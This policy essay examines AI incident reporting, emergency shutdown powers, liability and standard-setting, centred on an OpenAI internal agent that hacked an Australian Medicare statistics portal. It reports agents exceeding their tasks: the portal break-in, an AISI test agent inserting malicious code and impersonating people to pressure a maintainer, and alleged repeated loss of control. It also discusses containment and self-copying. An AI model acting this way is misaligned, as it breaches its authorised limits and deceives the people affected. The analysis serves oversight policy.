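Around four or five in the morning on June 19 in Canberra (June 18 in California), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and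 text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Nobody noticed the email until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

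OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident was minor in terms of privacy, but that a similar one elsewhere could be more serious. The agent had made the server carry out its instructions without a password and created a small test file there, and an agent with a different task might have created something harmful.

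The Australian government received the email 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not record the break-in for the first 54 days, a delay that only better monitoring would have shortened. A reporting deadline could have shortened the remaining 29 days.

### What California's rules would have required

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines such incidents narrowly, mainly as deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The Medicare break-in injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report.

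In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters reported that the agencies' November report recommends broader reporting and a 48-hour deadline. The deadline would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic danger, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Depending on the final wording, the wider definition would very likely cover an agent that breaks into a government server while researching health spending.

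If both rules had covered the incident, OpenAI's deadline would have depended on when the clock started:

| Time limit | Counting from the break-in | Counting from OpenAI's record of it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | July 4 | August 27 |
| 48 hours | June 21 | August 14 |

Both dates in the middle column fall before OpenAI had recorded the break-in. Counting from the break-in would give developers a strong reason to watch their agents, but would also penalise them for missing deadlines they didn't know about. Counted from discovery, OpenAI's email was two weeks late under the longer limit and almost four weeks late under the shorter one.

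Even a report filed on time would have gone to an emergency office in California, and SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. Services Australia would have received the warning only if someone had passed it on.

### What Australia proposes

On November 10, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident, but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of them. One is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Another is that it explore ways to encourage companies to report near misses.

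The same day, ministers announced plans for a new regulator and six obligations, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
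- notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first and fourth bear most directly on the Medicare case. The agent was internal, so controls that applied only to released products would not have covered it. The duty to notify would have brought the warning to the government's attention instead of leaving it in a public inbox. But "rapidly" doesn't set a specific deadline, and the government hasn't yet defined a notifiable incident or a frontier AI company. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June break-in would have violated the proposed rules.

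The OpenAI agent apparently broke no current law when it got into the data, Head Topics reports, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

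### Writing a reporting rule

**What counts as an incident.** On October 16, three American agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches its task limits or human oversight when no operator or attacker told it to. The Medicare break-in fits well because the definition depends on what the agent did, not on how much damage followed. The definition excludes agents hijacked by criminals, so a reporting rule would need to cover those attacks separately.

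**Near misses.** In 10 of 122 runs of AISI's cyber test, agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the runs. A reporting rule that counted only harm would exclude this attempt, even though only the maintainer's good judgement stopped it.

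Requiring developers to report every small overstep immediately, though, could overwhelm a regulator. A developer that runs millions of tests would have a lot to report even at a rate far below the 8% in AISI's deliberately permissive test, which doesn't apply to ordinary products. It would make more sense to require immediate notice when an agent reaches someone else's system, and a monthly summary of attempts that the developer's own barriers stopped. Eurasia Review suggests that each record should contain the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it, and the effects.

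A reporting deadline that runs from "discovery" could start at the first alert or at the end of an investigation. If it starts at the end, a company can postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. Cyprus handles this for cyber incidents by requiring an early warning within 6 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). A developer could send the first notice as soon as it has good reason to suspect an incident, and correct the details later.

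Fast reporting matters because the flaw an agent used is often still open. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after someone detected it, and now take about 10 hours. If he is right, even a 48-hour reporting deadline is slow for warning the victim, though it may be fast enough for a regulator that wants to understand the cause.

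Britain is considering a reporting duty for serious AI incidents and near misses. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objects that the duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. In the Medicare case, a duty limited to victims would have produced no report before September, because Services Australia didn't know anything had happened. The developer has the agent's logs, so it should have to tell both the victim and the victim's government.

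Someone also has to read the report. The Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, warns that a reporting duty has limited value if the receiving team can't act on the reports. Services Australia had a team that could confirm the flaw, but the email went to an inbox the team checked once a day.

**Protection for companies that report.** A developer that reports its own failure gives evidence to its regulator. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities may use some of the information companies give them, and the review suggests similar protections for AI incidents. Head Topics reports that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report in time, but Piper Alderman points out that the ministers' announcement didn't mention any such protection.

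This protection is easiest to justify for near misses, which an outsider might never find. It should cover the report, not the conduct it describes. If a company reports that it ignored three earlier warnings, a regulator might have to prove this from other evidence, but reporting it shouldn't make the company immune from liability.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees may know about an incident their company has decided not to report. A July 2025 version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, but the final law left contractors out. The November report would add contractors and former employees. Both groups matter because a contractor may be the one who reads an agent's logs, and people often feel free to speak only after they leave.

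Whistleblower protection also depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks or violations. If the law didn't require OpenAI to disclose the Medicare break-in, an employee who disclosed it would have had a weaker claim to protection.

### An order to stop

Incident reports are most useful if someone can act on them. California can't currently order a developer to shut down a model immediately. The November report proposes giving the state that power, which the legislature would have to create. UA.News describes how it would work.

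Officials could issue an order if they had compelling evidence that a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The developer would be responsible for containing the problem, and the state would intervene only if the developer refused or failed to do so.

The order would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, with a full shutdown as the last resort. If an agent were attacking a power company over the internet, for example, officials might cut off the agent's network access but leave the same model running for people who use it to summarise documents.

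The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could seek a temporary injunction to suspend it. The state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

This power would have made no difference in the Medicare case. The danger wasn't catastrophic, and nobody outside OpenAI knew about the break-in until long after it was over. It might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either, because the state can't stop an agent until someone notices what it is doing, and OpenAI didn't trace that attack to its own agents until a week after it ended.

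#### What the order can reach

An internal model is the easiest to stop, since all its copies should be on computers that the developer owns or rents. Al Bayan reports that companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test these plans and check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

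The November report concedes that it would be hard to disable models already running on independent servers. These include any model whose weights the developer has published or a thief has copied. Switching off a model also doesn't remove what its agents have left behind. For example, the malicious package from Anthropic's Mythos 5 could have kept running on other people's machines after Anthropic turned the model off.

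A power to stop is therefore most useful before a model leaves the developer's control. According to the Governor of California, the November report also calls for a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, so the state could intervene before anyone outside the company had a copy of the resulting model.

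#### Mistakes and misuse

Officials could shut down a model because of a false alarm. Suppose a shutdown would cost the model's users $20 million a day, and officials fear an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage. A five-day shutdown would cost $100 million, so it is worthwhile on average if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 10 percentage points. "Compelling" evidence probably means far more certainty than that, so requiring it would reduce mistaken shutdowns but also prevent some worthwhile ones.

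That trade is easier to accept because officials might also misuse the power. A governor could threaten a company that had criticised him, or help a favoured competitor. The part of the trigger about losing control would be the easiest to misuse, because experts disagree about how to measure that risk. A deadline for the first court hearing, published reasons and an automatic expiry date would make misuse harder. They would also limit the harm from an honest mistake, which matters because the order takes effect before a judge has seen the evidence.

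Governments might still stop models even if no statute gave them a specific power to do so. In June and July 2026, developers had to withdraw frontier models on national security grounds, according to National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*. A statute that specified when the power could be used and included a right of appeal would at least give developers a basis for challenging a decision.

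### Who pays for the damage

Liability lets injured people seek compensation, which a shutdown order doesn't provide. Under fault-based liability, an injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a monitoring system costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%, it prevents $4 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that decided not to buy it would look careless.

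For AI, nobody knows those percentages with much confidence, and the evidence is mostly in the developer's logs. A hospital harmed by an AI system may not be able to learn which precautions the developer considered. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the developer's system caused the harm, however careful the developer had been. Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT includes claims of both kinds, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

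Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that a court would never think of. But it can make them pay for harms they had no practical way to prevent, which may drive away small developers before large ones.

#### Whether an audit should protect a company

Some developers would like a passed audit to count in their favour in court. California's SB 813 partly does this by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

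A legislature could go further and protect any company that passes an audit from liability. This would give companies a strong reason to buy an audit, and to look for the easiest one. An audit of a public chatbot in May would have provided no information about an internal agent that broke into a health portal in June, yet full protection might have covered both.

Amodei's position that a careless company should be liable even if it followed every rule avoids this problem. It is also compatible with SB 813, because a judge can weigh an audit as evidence of care without treating it as conclusive. The drawback is that a developer can't know in advance whether it has done enough. But a developer usually knows more about its own system than the people who wrote the rules. If it notices a danger they missed, full protection from liability would remove much of its financial reason to fix it.

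#### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that were not written for AI, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or disturb a whole community.

The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

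The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had cooperated constructively, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Meta and Anthropic have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

The suit suggests that a state may not need a new AI law to take a developer to court over its testing. It also shows a drawback of California's narrow definition of reportable incidents. The figure of 80 came from an investigation, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The figure is also hard to interpret without a common definition of losing control, because it could mean 80 break-ins, which would be alarming, or 80 attempts that a sandbox stopped, which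 might be a sign of good monitoring.

#### Fines and criminal penalties

Fines don't require an injured person to sue, so they suit cases like Medicare, where the breach was serious but the damage was small. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine also depends on fault, because the Commission has to find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to give it information or access to a model.

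For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million. California's maximum fine for violating SB 53 is $1 million, or about 0.005% of a similar company's revenue. A company might earn far more than that by releasing a model a day earlier, so it could treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks even large fines fail because AI companies are so wealthy, and he wants the people in charge to face criminal liability. Australia's review asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in, which would be nearly impossible to show when an agent chose the target itself. They would have to show which steps were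 reasonable, and a company would need to know those steps before the agent started work.

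## Who writes the standard and how it is revised

Someone has to write down what the reasonable steps are before a company can take them or a court can judge whether it did. The developer, an industry group, a technical standards body or the state could do this.

| Author | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, because it has the models and the logs | Weeks | None | Weak, because other people bear most of the risk |
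| Industry group | Good, if members share what they know | Months | Little | Weak |
| Technical standards body | Depends on which experts take part | Years | Some, though companies often supply the experts | Moderate, because it follows an open procedure but answers to no voters |
| State | Limited, unless it can test models itself | Years for a law, less for an agency's rules | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Strongest, because voters can remove the people in charge |

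The developer is usually the first to learn that a rule has failed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone, and within about four months it was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools. No legislature works that fast, but OpenAI both set the new rule and judged whether it had complied.

Companies in an industry group can pool their knowledge, but they tend to write down what every member already accepts. The Frontier Model Forum calls its report on capability assessments a snapshot of current practices, so it is a better guide to what companies do than to what they should do. Broad principles are easier to agree on. On December 4, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, after talks convened by King Charles III. One principle is that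 "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." That sentence is too broad for an auditor to fail a company on. The principles also aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

A technical standards body publishes a standard once its members broadly agree. This works well for brakes, which engineers have understood for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that experts developed the existing risk-management standards for narrow AI systems, and that the science of frontier AI changes too fast for a stable consensus. Some newer safety practices may undermine the established ones. A standards body could therefore wait years for agreement, or publish sooner and risk endorsing a mistaken practice.

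The state has the best claim to act for the people at risk, but it depends on companies for much of what it knows. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even Britain's AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model. Press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. AISI has since started testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. An institute that could lose its access at any time may hesitate to recommend rules that developers dislike.

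No author does well on all four counts, so it makes sense to divide the work. The state could set the acceptable risk and have the final say, technical specialists could write the tests, and developers could propose methods and report when those methods fail.

### A pledge that its author withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen when one company writes and revises its own safety standard. Its original pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities had no exception for strong competition.

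Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety goals, Risk Reports and the narrower commitments to delay described earlier. If rivals are close behind, Anthropic can now continue without safeguards it once required.

Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any one company. Anthropic also cited the collective action problem it would face if it stopped alone.

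Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR supported the greater openness but worried that losing fixed trigger points could let danger increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasons explain why the pledge had become hard to keep, but they don't show that the risk it addressed had fallen. Unclear test results are, if anything, a reason for more caution. Anthropic did announce publicly that it no longer intended to keep the pledge, as a company should. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. Customers, governments and competitors had been able to read the pledge for more than two years, but none of them could hold Anthropic to it.

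California's SB 53 only partly fixes this. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change, so it can lawfully weaken a rule in its framework, even though it would be fined for breaking that rule while it was in force.

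### A law that had to wait for its standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, and relies on technical standards for the detail. These duties are separate from those for general-purpose models. A company that follows the official standards can presume it meets the matching legal duties.

In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the legal duties for these systems, citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Under the proposal, the duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or on a final date if it had not confirmed this in time.

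The amendment lawmakers adopted has fixed dates and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those used in sensitive areas such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Those inside products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

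The official reason is fair, because a small company can't easily prove that a system is accurate enough when nobody has said how to measure accuracy. But job applicants rejected by a faulty system must wait 16 more months for the Act's protection. Tying the start date to finished standards also gives companies that don't want the duties a reason to delay the standards, which their own staff can help write. Fixed dates remove that incentive, as long as lawmakers don't move them again.

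For general-purpose models, the EU has a Code of Practice that companies can rely on until formal standards exist. Independent experts led the drafting, which took less than a year.

### From best practice to a formal standard

Britain is also starting with something less formal, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026. The institute warns that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It is most concerned about risks that now appear during development, before the usual checks at release. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal are both examples.

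AISI plans to use its three years of testing to work out better practices with developers and its American counterpart. Those practices could later inform formal technical standards. AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

This order makes mistakes quicker to correct. If the AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends a way of isolating test agents and an agent gets out, AISI can correct its advice within days, whereas a standards committee might need a year. But the advice may never become a standard. AISI says that best practice "could" become one, but until someone decides when it must, a developer can ignore whichever parts cost the most.

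International agreement is slower still. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published a best-practice document on evaluations that leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and expert assessment of capabilities. The network says many of the document's practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to more specialised guides. Even so, the governments' shared guidance is least detailed on the kind of testing that went wrong in 2026.

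### Baselines set by governments

Under California's November report, the state, rather than developers, would set baseline standards. Random Lengths News names three professors and a former White House chief digital officer among the advisers, so not all of the report's expertise comes from the companies.

Two federal proposals would have government agencies write the standards. Senator Maria Cantwell wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, to write standards for AI that could cause a catastrophe, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that several agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. It models these levels on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory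 biosafety levels. Six months is ambitious, given how long Europe's standards have taken. The comparison with biosafety is also imperfect, because new software can change what a model can do, while a pathogen stays much the same from one laboratory to the next.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the voluntary White House Accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, it argues that companies can adapt voluntary commitments as the technology changes, and that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise. The risk of punishment gives a public promise an advantage over a private one, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. Cato also criticises the accord for leaving unclear when the government may intervene.

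Burnham wants governments to agree on safeguards in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host on November 27 and 28, 2027. The compact would build on his four proposed safeguards. 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

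An international standard could reach the American and Chinese developers that a British law can't, but it would need their governments' approval. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the planned compact will take and that Britain is unlikely to make a substantial move in Miami. One official describes the plan as close to a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble, but it might leave out the countries where companies build the most capable models.

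If developers keep making major releases about every 110 days, they will make around three more before the summit. Britain can pursue both a compact and a law. Its own law would give it a tested text to offer other governments and some protection if the talks fail.

### Fixed rules or required outcomes

Whoever writes the standard can tell developers what to do or what to achieve. Here is one requirement, for tests of a model's hacking ability, written both ways:

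- **Fixed rule:** "Test computers must connect to outside networks only through a monitored gateway that permits a written list of addresses."
- **Required outcome:** "No agent under test may be able to affect a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. The developer must show this before the test begins."

An inspector could check the fixed rule in an afternoon, and a small developer could follow it without hiring anyone to argue its case. But an agent might escape through an address on the approved list, and the developer would still have complied. The required outcome covers escape by any route, including ones nobody has thought of. It is harder to enforce because the developer and the inspector may disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, and they may have no proof that it was inadequate until a break-in happens.

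American agencies used both approaches in their voluntary guidance of October 16. They recommend strict lists of permitted network addresses and advise starting a training run only when leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The second recommendation is weak because it depends on the judgement of people who want the run to start. The agencies also tell developers to expect that AI agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, which is a good reason not to rely on the list alone.

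A better combination would make the outcome the legal duty and the fixed rule a minimum. Following the rule would count as evidence that a developer had met its duty, unless the developer knew of a way around the rule. Officials could then update the list of technical measures without asking the legislature to redefine the duty.

### What a revision clause must say

Fixed rules go out of date quickly, and even when a standard requires an outcome instead, the tests for that outcome may need updating. Ziosi and colleagues write in the Carnegie report that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A revision clause eases this problem because it lets lawmakers act on incomplete evidence and correct the rule later.

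The revision clause should first specify what triggers a review. Triggers should include serious incidents and near misses, which the American agencies define as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Other triggers could include a model that crosses a capability threshold or a new technique that defeats a required safeguard. The review should start automatically, because the people who wrote a failed rule may be reluctant to reopen it.

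The standard also needs a regular revision schedule, since some rules become outdated without any incident. A yearly review, as in SB 53, would miss two or three major releases. A review every six months would be better for technical measures, but the limit on acceptable risk should change less often. However, outsiders struggle to compare a company's record over time when its rules change every four months or so. Anthropic, for example, was on the ninth version of its rules after 34 months.

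Weakening a requirement should be harder than strengthening one. A regulator might tighten a rule within days of an attack, but relax it only after publishing the evidence, hearing objections and getting the agreement of a body that doesn't answer to developers. The evidence should show that the danger has fallen or that a replacement protects people equally well. Under that test, Anthropic could not have withdrawn its pledge merely because competitors were close behind. OpenAI would also need to change its framework, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them.

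If rules are hard to relax, useless ones can stay in place, so the clause should let anyone request a requirement's removal and should set a deadline for the response. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let its regulator change the thresholds only in ways that release developers from their duties.

Finally, the clause must specify which rule applies during a review. The old requirement should normally stay in force until its replacement takes effect, so that nobody gains from a slow review. If the old rule is itself dangerous, the regulator could issue a temporary one that expires after, say, 90 days. Where no rule exists yet, an interim code like the EU's is better than nothing.

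### State rules and federal preemption

In the United States, a revision can also come from Congress, which can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption).

The case for preemption starts with the differences between state laws. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, New York gives them 72 hours, and Illinois requires outside audits that California doesn't. A developer with one model must track several definitions, forms and deadlines, which is hardest for a company with few lawyers. State laws also raise a democratic objection, because a model is usually the same product everywhere. A rule that California's legislators write may shape what people in Ohio can use, although Ohioans can't vote for those legislators.

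A developer can meet many of these differing requirements at once. If it reports every qualifying incident within 72 hours, it also meets the 15-day deadline. Congress could standardise the definitions and the form and still let states require faster reports. Rules conflict when a developer can't obey both, for example if one state requires it to publish a test that another requires it to keep secret.

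In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block state AI laws without putting any federal safety law in their place, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Amodei opposed the attempt. Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, agrees with him that states should be free to go further on frontier safety, and would accept at most a very narrow preemption limited to what the federal law already regulates. He is more open to national rules on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels.

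Preemption matters more if Congress finds it hard to revise its own law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. If Congress passed a weak law that also blocked the states, a president who liked it could keep it in place for years.

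Congress could reduce that danger by giving preemption an expiry date. A federal rule might override state rules on the same narrow subject for two years, and continue to do so only if the agency had completed its reviews on time. Developers would have a single rule as long as the agency kept it up to date, and states could regulate again if the agency stopped.
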